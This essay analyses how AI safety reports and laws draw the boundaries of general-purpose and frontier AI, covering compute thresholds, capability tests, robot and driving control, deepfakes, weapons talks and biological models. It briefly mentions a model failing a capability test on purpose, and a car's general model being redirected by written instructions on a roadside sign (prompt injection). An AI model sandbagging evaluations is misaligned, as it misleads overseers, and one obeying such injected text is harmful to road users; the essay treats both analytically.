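Reinforcement learning in post-training can still take a lot of computation, and a total that includes it, like Anthropic's, will be higher. But an operation in post-training may add much more or much less capability than one in pretraining, and both add the same amount to the total.

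In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss has a clear advantage over compute because better data and algorithms lower it even when compute stays the same. Kaplan welcomed the idea but listed three drawbacks. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, developers can shift the number by changing how they train or measure, and a limit on it might push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Companies also measure loss with their own code, so one company's loss can't be compared with another's.

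Reasoning when a model is used adds capability that no measure of its training includes. Many models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and users can often pay for longer ones. Ho and colleagues therefore score a model at a particular setting, such as "o3-high" or Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 64,000 tokens of thinking.

It is hard to tell how much of the recent progress comes from this. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that developers began using more computation for answers, more reinforcement learning and written reasoning within the same few months. Progress sped up around then on three of the four measures Epoch AI examined. The exception was based on WeirdML, a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

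Distillation is the most awkward case for a legal threshold because the Commission's guidelines for ordinary general-purpose models don't count the teacher's training compute. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate because the extra computation would have distorted it, so their sixfold rate doesn't include this shortcut. A developer with access to a strong teacher might therefore reproduce some of its abilities with much less compute than the table suggests.

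### What capability tests can establish

Capability tests avoid these problems because they measure what a system can do, regardless of the resources used to train it. They also come closer to measuring what most people worry about. Some developers have published safety frameworks in which they name dangerous capabilities in advance, test for them, and link the results to decisions about development and release.

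One weakness is saturation, where models do so well on a test that it no longer separates them. Ho and colleagues model benchmark scores with the same kind of S-shaped curve used for the ability scales. Suppose the curve's steepness, k, is 5 and two models are 0.2 units apart, about the range covered by the top ten models. If the weaker model is exactly at the benchmark's difficulty, the scores are 50% and 73%. If it is one unit above that difficulty, they are 99.3% and 99.8%, a difference that a few mislabelled questions could hide. A benchmark that is far too hard also fails to separate the models, because both score close to zero.

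A saturated test can no longer establish that a model is safe. Companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that it can't do certain things, which requires tests that the model fails. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* makes this argument and suggests testing models on unsolved problems. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has had similar difficulties. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

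Models are also better at some tasks than others. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than expected from their overall scores, and worse on one that used images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A single cut-off could therefore miss a model that is mediocre overall but excellent at finding security holes. Separate cut-offs for each dangerous ability would catch it, but there would then be several frontiers with different leaders.

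Results also depend on how hard the testers try. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives two forecasts for each of three benchmarks, one for low and one for high "elicitation", the amount of work put into the prompts, the tools and the software around the model. A patient, well-funded criminal may put in more of this work than testers working to a deadline.

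This makes success on a capability test stronger evidence than failure. A model that completes a dangerous task can do it, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, another tool or ten times as many attempts, or might have failed on purpose. Capability tests are therefore better for showing that a model belongs in a class than for showing that it doesn't. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, went further in a call for research proposals, arguing that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role that companies and governments expected of them.

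### Unreleased models

All these methods are harder to apply to models that only their developers can use. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article about Kaplan's charts, highlights three internal Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. None of them was public in early December. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. OpenAI's chart also included an unreleased model from November.

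The public frontier is therefore some distance behind the real one. A company could release a model that matches everything on the market and still trails what its rivals use internally. Nobody outside those companies could make the comparison, even with public rankings such as Epoch AI's.

Even invited outsiders can publish only part of what they find. METR had unusual access to Anthropic when it examined how much AI was speeding up research there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. That is a reasonable motive, but readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

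Compute has an advantage here because the EU AI Act's duty to notify can begin before a model is finished. But the Act's research exemption means that a model a company keeps purely for its own research may never come under that duty.

### What follows the leaders

The 2026 Singapore Consensus estimates that the best open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the public frontier. At the sixfold yearly rate of decline in required computation, a capability that first took 10²⁶ operations would take about 6.4 × 10²⁵ after three months and 1.7 × 10²⁵ after twelve. The developer of an open model could therefore match a former leader while staying below California's threshold, though probably not the EU's.

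Developers with small budgets also improve, but more slowly. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone add about 0.3 units of capability a year at constant training compute, compared with 0.55 at the frontier. A developer that never increases its compute therefore falls further behind the leaders each year but still eventually passes any fixed level. At that rate, it would get from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's level of October 2024 (1.97) to GPT-5's (2.65) in a little over two years.

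An ability may become more dangerous once it is no longer new, as with nudification tools, and a report that covers only the leading models would miss this. Suppose that in January a leading model becomes the first that can find a certain kind of security hole. The next report describes the ability while a single company controls access to it, watches for misuse and can close an attacker's account. A year later, the report covers newer models instead, but anyone can now download a model with the same ability and remove its safeguards.

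Studying the leading models first is useful because their abilities show what cheaper models will probably be able to do 3 to 12 months later, and software makers can use that time to fix vulnerabilities. But someone has to check later whether they did, and how many people have the ability by then. The relative definition of the frontier hinders this follow-up, because the model that first showed the ability stops counting as a frontier model after a few months, and the cheaper ones that copy it may never qualify.

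## How do multimodal systems complicate the boundary?

The number of modalities a model handles doesn't determine how general it is, so the 2025 International AI Safety Report doesn't require a general-purpose model to handle more than one. But adding a modality can let a model do new kinds of work. For example, a language model that also takes in images can comment on an X-ray or guide a robot's hand. Modalities are also hard to count, because text can represent other types of data. A model that produces only text can write a program that draws a picture, plays a tune or runs a motor.

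Multimodal systems make it harder to set a report's scope in two ways. General-purpose models now do jobs, such as controlling robots, that reports used to exclude along with narrow AI. And generators of fake images and voices do serious harm even when they are well behind the frontier, so a report that focuses on the leading models can miss them.

### Language models that control robots

In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues list "robotics and navigation systems" as a type of general-purpose AI and give six examples, including Google's Gemini Robotics. They also write that most experts think general-purpose AI can't yet do useful physical work such as housework. The two statements are compatible, because a robot controller can attempt many different tasks and be bad at most of them.

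By the autumn of 2026 the controllers were getting better. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. After five rounds the painting was very good. A single demonstration by an employee of the model's developer is weak evidence about robots in general.

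*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, is a more systematic test. It gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano, delivering checkmate on a chessboard, carrying a box to a shelf and watering plants. For each task, a model had five practice episodes, from which it could keep only the files it wrote, such as notes and code. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details, starting each with a copy of those files.

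GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Thirty of Astra's successes came from three tasks that it never failed: the piano, adding numbers on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart at a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The experts' view from February still seems right about laundry, but it no longer holds for robot control as a whole.

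Dedicated robot software isn't clearly better, either. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks robot-control systems by their results on a range of benchmarks. In November 2026, large language models held the top two places, ahead of every system built specifically for robots. On five benchmarks that Playground has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time had risen from 25% to 43% in three months. Specialised chess engines are still far ahead of general models, so whether a general model can replace a narrow program depends on the task.

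How well a language model can control a robot also depends on how engineers connect the two. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to move a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a trained controller. Artificial Analysis describes its set-up as direct control by the language model. The difference in results may come from newer models or from the software between the model and the robot.

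Like Queen, the Princeton chess program, a robot with a trained controller combines a general-purpose part with a narrow one. Under the 2025 edition's definition, the whole robot counts as general-purpose AI if it is "based on" a general-purpose model, but the definition doesn't specify how much of the work that model must do. A car that steers with narrow software and has a chatbot to answer passengers' questions also contains a general-purpose model, but few people would call its steering general-purpose.

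### Cars and drones

The 2026 Singapore Consensus excludes narrow systems, such as self-driving cars. This line was easy to apply when driving software could do nothing else. It is less clear whether the exclusion should still apply when a general-purpose model drives the car.

The exclusion is better read as applying to narrow systems, with cars as an example that was accurate at the time, because Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues present it as a consequence of their definition of general-purpose AI. On this reading, a car that runs on a general model would be in scope. It would be out of scope if the exclusion applied to all cars, whatever software they run.

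Their treatment of drones supports this reading. They ask researchers to use simulations to find out whether general-purpose vision models could enable many people to use and misuse autonomous drones. Until now, making a drone follow a particular person has required purpose-built tracking software and someone with the skill to build or adapt it. If a model that anyone can download could pick out a person from a written description and send the flight commands, far more people could do the same, even though the drone might behave exactly as before. The increase would be due to the model's generality and availability.

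The main reason for leaving out narrow AI was that other people already understood its risks better. That reason also stops applying when a general model takes over the job. Engineers have studied dedicated driving software for years, but their findings may not carry over to a general model that drives. For example, a program that only keeps a car in its lane can't follow written instructions, so nobody had a reason to test whether they could redirect it. A general model can follow them, so someone might be able to redirect the car with a message on a roadside sign. Security researchers call this kind of attack "prompt injection", and the Singapore agenda lists defences against it among the priorities for AI agents.

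General models are still poorly suited to steering a car at high speed. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, attributes the long gaps between their commands to slow reasoning and limited internet speeds. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car would travel about 56 metres during a two-second gap. The essay says engineers will probably overcome such limits. Until they do, a general model is more likely to choose a route or handle an unusual situation while a fast, specialised controller steers, which makes the car another mixed system.

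### Where the talks on autonomous weapons stand

The 2025 edition left out autonomous weapons partly because other forums cover them. The main one is a series of UN talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), on 21 November 2026 the member states gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draw up an international instrument, but postponed deciding whether it will be legally binding.

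Most states wanted binding rules, but the convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. Some countries objected to the word "negotiate", and The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that they settled on "elaborate" instead. The conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said the experts should work out which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate. Campaigners called the mandate watered down.

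Unlike the safety reports, the talks define their subject by function. UN guidance describes autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A drone that picks its own targets is therefore an autonomous weapon whether it runs on a dedicated tracking program or a general-purpose vision model. This means the talks can cover weapons that run on general-purpose models, which the 2025 edition overlooked when it classed all autonomous weapons as narrow AI.

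Diplomats who discuss a weapon are less likely to deal with the model inside it. They have no particular reason to ask whether a model that anyone can download could guide the weapon, or how easily someone could remove the model's safeguards. Those questions concern general-purpose AI, and the Singapore agenda's request for drone tests comes much closer to addressing them.

The definition also leaves out systems that only advise. Suppose an officer asks a general-purpose model for a list of targets and approves each one before anyone fires. Because a human has intervened, the system isn't an autonomous weapon under the UN guidance, even if the officer approves the whole list in a minute. The UN's scientific panel excludes military uses, and the 2026 safety report covers the model but has no section on warfare. "Other fora" probably don't cover this case either.

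### Sexual deepfakes and cloned voices

The safety reports have always covered fake images and voices. But the 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier, which makes sexual deepfakes (realistic fake sexual images or videos of real people) hard to place, because the people who make them rarely need a leading model.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2%, or roughly 350 people, said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. The real share could be higher, since some victims never find out. Criminals also clone the voices of executives and family members to trick people into sending money. In one study, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time.

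Many of the tools for making abusive images are free or cheap, need no technical skill and let people stay anonymous. Leading companies usually build safeguards into their models, so people who want such images have a reason to choose a weaker model without them. Which model ranks highest matters little for one of the Singapore agenda's research priorities, which is to remove open models' ability to "nudify" people so that later fine-tuning does not restore it.

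Some of the tools aren't obviously general-purpose, either. A "nudify" app, which does only one thing, falls within the 2025 edition's definition if its maker adapted a general image generator, but not if the maker trained a model for that purpose alone. Voice cloning fits even less well. Bengio, Clare and colleagues include audio among the outputs of general-purpose AI, but their table of examples has categories for image and video generators and none for voice generators. The European Commission's guidance on the EU AI Act treats a program that only turns text into speech as too narrow to be general-purpose. A report may therefore discuss a fraud as a risk of general-purpose AI when the program used to commit it isn't general-purpose under EU law.

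Whether these harms are "emerging risks" depends on what it means for a risk to "arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". If it means that the risk first appeared with the leading models of its time, sexual deepfakes and cloned voices qualify, since only the best generators could once make convincing fakes. But so do many other risks, including some that the 2026 edition dropped, such as biased answers from chatbots. If it means that today's leading models cause the risk, the edition was right to drop older problems, but most sexual deepfakes don't belong in it either.

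Bengio, Clare and colleagues could reply that better models make the fakes more convincing. They show images that leading generators made from the same prompt at four dates between March 2022 and November 2025, and the improvement is obvious. This matters for fraud, because a cloned voice has to fool someone, but it probably matters less each year. If listeners already accept 80% of cloned voices, a perfect clone could raise that figure by at most 20 percentage points.

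The argument is even weaker for sexual images. Bengio, Clare and colleagues themselves point out that some content, such as child sexual abuse material, does harm even when everyone knows a computer generated it. A schoolgirl whose classmates pass around a fake nude image of her is a victim whether or not they think it is a photograph. The abuse doesn't depend on realism, though more realism can make it worse.

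Their other justification, uncertainty, is stronger than it first appears. They call the evidence of harm from AI-generated media robust, but also report that nobody has reliable figures on how common or severe the harm is, partly because embarrassed victims don't come forward. One can be sure that a harm exists and still be very unsure of its size. But the same is true of bias and privacy violations, which no longer have their own sections.

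Including deepfakes and cloned voices was therefore sensible, but the edition's own criteria don't fully explain it. A more direct justification would be that these harms are serious and growing, and that general-purpose models helped cause them. That justification doesn't involve the frontier, and a writer who adopted it would have to reconsider the topics left out.

### A different frontier for each modality

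Models rank differently on different types of data, so the frontier may not be a single group of models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the main score is the estimated chance that a model answers all four correctly four times each. Because that takes 16 correct answers, a model that was right 99% of the time would score only about 85% (0.99¹⁶) if its errors were independent.

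These are the scores for five of the models, in percent:

| Model | Maths and algorithms | Reasoning and language | Space and position | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3 | 88.9 | 90.1 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.5 | 83.7 | 73.1 | 69.9 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 93.3 | 83.7 | 62.4 | 47.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 86.6 | 74.2 | 72.0 | 71.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.8 | 81.5 | 33.4 | 30.5 |

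GPT-6.2 Astra comes first or joint first in every category, but the order below it varies. Gemini 4 Hydrogen is about 7 points ahead of GPT-6.1 Terra in maths and algorithms but more than 23 points behind it in vision. Terra's lead in vision is the more reliable result, because the margins of error hardly overlap for the vision scores but overlap a good deal for the maths scores.

Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). One would expect many such errors, since 58% of the questions include an image, but this doesn't explain all of them. If perception errors occurred only on questions with images, those 316 questions produced at least 73% of the wrong answers and the 228 text-only questions at most 27%. The ratio per question is then at least:

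(73 ÷ 316) ÷ (27 ÷ 228) ≈ 2

Questions with an image therefore led to at least about twice as many wrong answers as questions without one. The figures are less informative about everyday use because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong. A further limitation is that another AI model assigned the causes of the errors, though a second one attributed nearly the same share, 72%, to visual perception.

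People have the opposite pattern. On a larger set of candidate questions, they did best on vision, with 84% correct, and worst on maths and algorithms, with 76%. It is therefore risky to use a model's mathematical ability to predict how well it would do on a visual task, such as noticing a child behind a parked car.

When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its score for maths and algorithms rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its vision score rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Longer reasoning accounts for some of the recent progress at the frontier, so a ranking based mainly on text may overstate progress in vision.

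Vision also consists of many abilities. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides it into 21, such as counting, tracking objects and perceiving colour. GPT-6 Astra was the sole leader in 11 of them, Qwen-3.8-Max in five and Seed-Evolving in two. Counting was hard for every model. Before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra to the comparison, all eight models had failed on 62% of the counting questions in each of three attempts.

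Both benchmarks test how well models understand images, not how well they generate them. The best model for making deepfakes may be very bad at counting mugs, and some models that count perfectly may not generate images at all, so "the frontier in images" refers to at least two different rankings. The 2026 safety report partly addresses this by listing image generators separately from language systems, but that helps only with the best generators, and most of the abuse doesn't require them.

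### Excluding a type of system or excluding a use

A report that leaves out "narrow AI" excludes a type of system, while the UN panel excludes a use when it leaves out military applications. Excluding by type and excluding by use have the same result as long as each job has its own kind of software, but different results once a general model can do the job.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a general-purpose model on driving data to steer a delivery van, and a rival trains a model from scratch to steer an identical van. One report excludes narrow AI, and another excludes driving. Both follow the 2025 edition in counting an adapted general-purpose model as general-purpose.

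| Case | Report that excludes narrow AI | Report that excludes driving |
|---|---|---|
| The van with the model trained from scratch hits a cyclist | Outside | Outside |
| The van with the adapted general model hits a cyclist | Inside | Outside |
| The adapted model, parked for the night, helps someone write malware | Inside | Inside |
| A narrow program sets the van's insurance premium unfairly | Outside | Inside, unless another rule excludes it |

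Suppose two self-driving vans, one run by narrow AI and the other by a general-purpose model, each hit a cyclist and cause identical injuries. A report that excludes narrow AI would cover only the second collision. A reader judging the safety of self-driving vans would have half the evidence, selected by how engineers built the software. Excluding driving altogether avoids this problem. It is also easier to defend, provided that a road-safety authority investigates both collisions.

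But a report that excludes driving can miss information about the model. Suppose the adapted van stops in the middle of a junction because someone has taped a written instruction to a lamp post. The report would exclude the incident because it happened during driving, and a road-safety authority would probably treat it as a fault in one make of van. The weakness that caused it, however, is in the general-purpose model and may also affect an assistant that reads email or a robot in a warehouse.

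Excluding driving also raises the same problem as the UN panel's military exclusion, because evaluators can't know before release who will use the model or for what. They would have to test its general abilities anyway. After release, the van's model would move in and out of scope each day as it switched between driving and other tasks.

These problems are smaller if the report excludes a specific kind of harm. It could leave ordinary collisions to the road-safety authorities and still cover weaknesses that the van's model shares with other products. It would then cover the lamp-post incident but neither case involving a cyclist. To decide which failures are ordinary, the writers could ask whether the van with the purpose-built model could have failed in the same way.

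Such a report might still leave out the adapted van if it also concentrated on the most capable systems. A model that steers has to respond in a fraction of a second, and the easiest way to achieve that is to run a small model on board. That model would probably be well behind the frontier even when the van was new.

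## Are biological models general-purpose or narrow?

Some AI models can do many things within one science and nothing outside it. The best-known ones are in biology. AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind, takes descriptions of molecules, such as a protein's amino acid sequence and the chemical structure of a possible drug. It predicts where the atoms will be when the molecules are together, so a biologist can see whether the drug is likely to fit the protein.

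Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, takes a DNA sequence, written in the four letters that stand for DNA's building blocks, and predicts the next letter, much as a language model predicts the next word. If changing one letter makes a sequence much less probable according to the model, the change may damage the gene. Evo 2 can also generate new sequences. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes it as supporting biological design on the scale of whole genomes.

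Neither model can answer an email or describe a photograph. Whether they are general-purpose depends on whether "a wide variety of tasks" must span more than one field.

### The safety reports' reasons

In the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio also counts a model as general-purpose if it works in only one field, provided that it can do many tasks there and they differ enough from each other. One such field is structural biology, the study of the shapes of biological molecules. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues put more weight on adaptability. They point out that models trained to predict protein structures also help predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind, and design cyclic peptides, which are short ring-shaped chains of amino acids.

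The 2025 wording is about what a model can do, and AlphaFold 3 is a doubtful case. A biologist can read both the way two proteins interact and the place where a drug binds from the same kind of predicted structure. A street map is useful to couriers, tourists and ambulance crews, but drawing it is still one task. Designing a new peptide is more clearly separate, because there is no finished molecule to start from. Evo 2 has a better claim, since judging a mutation and writing a new sequence are different jobs. (Oddly, the 2026 edition lists it among predictors of molecular structures, though what it generates is sequences.)

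Adaptability is easier to check, because researchers publish what they build. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* describes how they adapted AlphaFold 2, the previous version, into one model that predicts whether a change to a protein disrupts its function and another that handles groups of proteins. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, from April 2026, covers 1,196 models, 253 of them fine-tuned from an existing model. Of these, 58 build on ESM-2, which learned from protein sequences roughly as Evo 2 learned from DNA, and only seven build on AlphaFold 2. These counts also reflect how easy each model is to get and modify, but they suggest that the adaptability argument is stronger for sequence models than for AlphaFold.

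### Weather models and chess variants

If the argument is sound, it should apply outside biology too. Suppose a developer trains a model on decades of weather records and then fine-tunes versions of it to forecast air pollution, ocean waves and river floods. These tasks differ at least as much as finding binding sites differs from predicting protein interactions. Neither edition's wording would exclude such a model, but neither edition lists one.

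A chess program that also plays variants, with extra pieces or a larger board, is easier to exclude. It is still narrow because its tasks are all very similar. In every variant, it searches through moves and picks the best one. If its developers could retrain it for Go and poker, the adaptability argument would start to apply, even though it would still only play games.

| Model | Distinct tasks in one domain? | Adaptable to varied tasks? | Meets the EU's indicative criterion? |
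|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | Doubtful, though the 2025 edition includes it | Yes | No |
| Evo 2 | Probably | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| Weather model with versions for pollution, waves and floods | Arguably | Yes | No |
| Chess program that plays variants | No | Only to other games | No |

Other experts classify biological models as narrow. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, calls biological tools "narrow but highly capable". Morris and colleagues, at the company that made AlphaFold, classified an earlier version of it as superhuman narrow AI, alongside the chess program Stockfish. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was also in the writing group of the 2026 safety report, which counts some of the same tools as general-purpose, so the disagreement doesn't divide scientists into two separate camps.

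The safety reports probably include these models mainly because, unlike chess programs, they matter for biological risk. That is a good reason to cover them, but it is unrelated to how general they are. The reports lack the Bletchley Declaration's clause on harmful narrow AI, so they can cover a dangerous biological model as a subject in its own right only by calling it general-purpose.

Such labels can affect which models a study includes. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, 2026), a short hackathon paper, set out to find which laws cover protein engineering models. It took its list of models from Epoch AI's data, which classes ESM-2 and ESM-3 as "general-purpose" along with the leading chatbots. The study therefore left out two of the most influential protein models.

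### The EU's output test

The European Commission's indicative criterion gives the opposite answer to the safety reports. Evo 2 very probably meets the condition on training compute. It has 40 billion parameters, so by the usual formula it would pass 10²³ FLOP after

10²³ ÷ (6 × 4 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 4.2 × 10¹¹ training tokens,

or about 420 billion. Epoch AI puts the largest training runs for biology at about 10²⁴ FLOP and names Evo 2 among the largest biological models.

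The condition on output keeps these models from counting as general-purpose. AlphaFold 3 produces the positions of atoms, which are not language, images or video. Evo 2 produces DNA sequences, and the Commission's reasons for choosing language don't apply to them because no one can use them to discuss or reason about other subjects. One could argue that DNA sequences are still a kind of text, since they consist of letters, researchers call such models "nucleotide language models", and the Commission counts computer code as text.

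Both models could still qualify as exceptions. Until they do, they fall outside the general-purpose category, as do the Commission's weather model and chess-playing model. This classification is consistent, unlike the safety reports' treatment of such models.

Peppin (2025) notes that the AI Act mentions biological risks in the context of the systemic risks of general-purpose models. The Act's stricter duties can therefore cover a chatbot that knows some biology, but by default they don't cover a model built only for biology.

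### A lower American threshold, now revoked

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that, as an interim rule, required developers to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models that used "primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The reports had to cover cybersecurity, plans for managing risks, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to bring out dangerous behaviour. The clause set its thresholds by training compute and type of data and didn't mention how many tasks a model could do, so it left open whether biological models are general-purpose.

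When Epoch AI examined the rule, one biological model was clearly over the lower threshold. The Chinese protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B has 100 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 10²³ training operations. More than a dozen other biological models were within a factor of ten of the threshold.

The weak point was the word "primarily". A model trained with 10²⁵ operations typically learns from around ten trillion tokens, and Epoch AI pointed out that these could include all of the roughly 7 billion protein sequences in public databases. If the average sequence has 300 amino acids and each counts as one token, the proteins come to

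7 × 10⁹ × 300 = 2.1 × 10¹² tokens,

about a fifth of the total. Such a model would not be primarily biological and would be well under 10²⁶, so its developer would have had nothing to report. It might nevertheless match or outperform smaller models that were over the lower threshold.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Later orders emphasized removing barriers to AI development and told agencies to revise the rules on risky biological research and on screening orders for synthetic DNA. As of April 2026, Manlangit and colleagues had found no equivalent replacement. California's law isn't an equivalent either, because its threshold of 10²⁶ is about a hundred times the compute used in the largest training runs in biology.

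Restoring the old threshold would help only a little. Epoch AI found estimates of training compute for a small share of the models in its database, ranging from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP. Progress in biology seems to depend more on the amount and quality of data than on compute. A threshold of 10²³ FLOP would have covered a few of the largest models, which aren't necessarily the most worrying.

### Where the 23% comes from

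The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*, published by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in September 2025, found that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. The 2026 safety report includes both figures.

Zakaria (2026), one of its co-authors, explains the method in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. The team defined eight categories, such as protein engineering, vaccine design and the automation of experiments. It found 1,131 tools, narrowed them to 57 finalists, and gave each finalist a composite score based on its capabilities relevant to misuse and on its maturity and availability.

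RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools (23%) "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they need case-by-case follow-up. The second percentage therefore represents about eight of the 13 Red tools, and reclassifying one would move it by almost 8 percentage points.

The finalists were state-of-the-art tools, so the 23% doesn't apply to biological AI in general. Nobody rated the other 1,074 tools, and if none of them deserved a Red rating, the share of all the tools rated Red would be about 1%. Availability was part of the score, so it is unsurprising that most Red tools were open source. Zakaria presents the index as a way to choose which tools to examine more deeply, so a Red rating doesn't mean that anyone has shown a tool can cause serious harm.

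The index doesn't name its finalists, apparently to avoid pointing people towards dangerous tools. That is sensible, but readers can't tell whether AlphaFold 3 or Evo 2 is among them, or how many of the 13 are broad enough to meet the safety report's own definition of general-purpose AI. Some may do only one job. The figure is therefore useful evidence about biological tools, but limited evidence about general-purpose ones.

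### When a general model operates the tool

Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that general-purpose agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can now run specialised biological tools for people who describe what they want in ordinary language. An assessment could cover the general-purpose model, the biological tool or the two together.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that testers ask people to design an enzyme that removes stains in cold water, and record how many succeed.

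| | Tool alone | Chatbot alone | Chatbot that operates the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 2% | 3% | 40% |
| Specialists | 60% | 10% | 65% |

If each were tested alone, the chatbot would seem nearly useless for this job and the tool would seem useful only to specialists. Only a test of the two together would show what novices can do. But someone who saw only the last column might credit the chatbot with the specialists' success, most of which comes from the tool.

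The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the two technologies together, because the combination may have capabilities that aren't apparent when evaluators test either one alone. The Belfer Center at Harvard attributes the risk to a broader combination of frontier models, biological data and manufacturing, each of which is useful on its own.

This is the right approach for a report on general-purpose AI, and it needs no new definition. The 2025 edition's rule already covers a chatbot that operates a protein-design tool, and the tool is part of the chatbot, just as the chess network is part of Queen. The writers can examine the tool without claiming that the tool itself is general-purpose.

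Testing every combination of model and tool would be difficult because there are so many. Ten general models and the index's 57 finalists make 570 pairs. If each model can use two tools at once, there are 10 × (57 × 56 ÷ 2) = 15,960 combinations, and a new release of any model or tool makes some of the results out of date. Evaluators would have to choose a few, presumably starting with the strongest agents and the tools that already cause the most concern.

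Bengio, Clare and colleagues say that evaluations generally test individual tools, which could make the risk look smaller or larger than it is. They also found little research on how much easier a chat interface makes a tool to use, and the overall effect on risk is unclear.

### Together or apart?

A report that covers only the combination of a chatbot and a biological tool leaves out specialists who use the tool by hand. In the made-up example, these specialists succeed 60% of the time without a chatbot, and a report limited to general-purpose systems would omit that result unless it also covered the tool.

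There is a good case for assessing such tools separately. Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that they may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need a distinct policy response. Their developers also differ, since universities produce most published biology models while well-funded companies dominate the frontier of language models. A developer can train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, but that safeguard doesn't carry over easily to a model whose input is a string of DNA letters.

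Grouping both kinds together can also produce misleading averages. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 3.2% of the models in its database, but for 95% of the leading language models and 1.4% of the rest.

The best argument for including biological tools in general-purpose reports is that otherwise they may get very little attention. Only 2.5% of the models in the database had a documented risk assessment, and leading language models accounted for 60% of those. The Frontier Model Forum says the companies that build general models aren't in a position to monitor biological tools as a whole. The boundaries between design tools, biological foundation models and general AI are also blurring, according to Zakaria, who warns that fixed categories miss the risks in between. In 2025, for instance, a model from Google's Gemma family, which began as general language models, produced a new hypothesis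 about how cancer cells behave. The ancestry rule would make such a model general-purpose, but Evo 2 was trained from scratch on DNA, so it has to qualify by its breadth.

On balance, it seems better to assess biological tools separately, provided someone does it. RAND is building a successor to the index, an observatory that will rate new biological tools as they appear. It will publish summaries and share the details only with trusted governments. According to RAND, the observatory will rate the tools but not the chatbots that operate them, so general-purpose reports would still have to cover what a novice can do with the two together.
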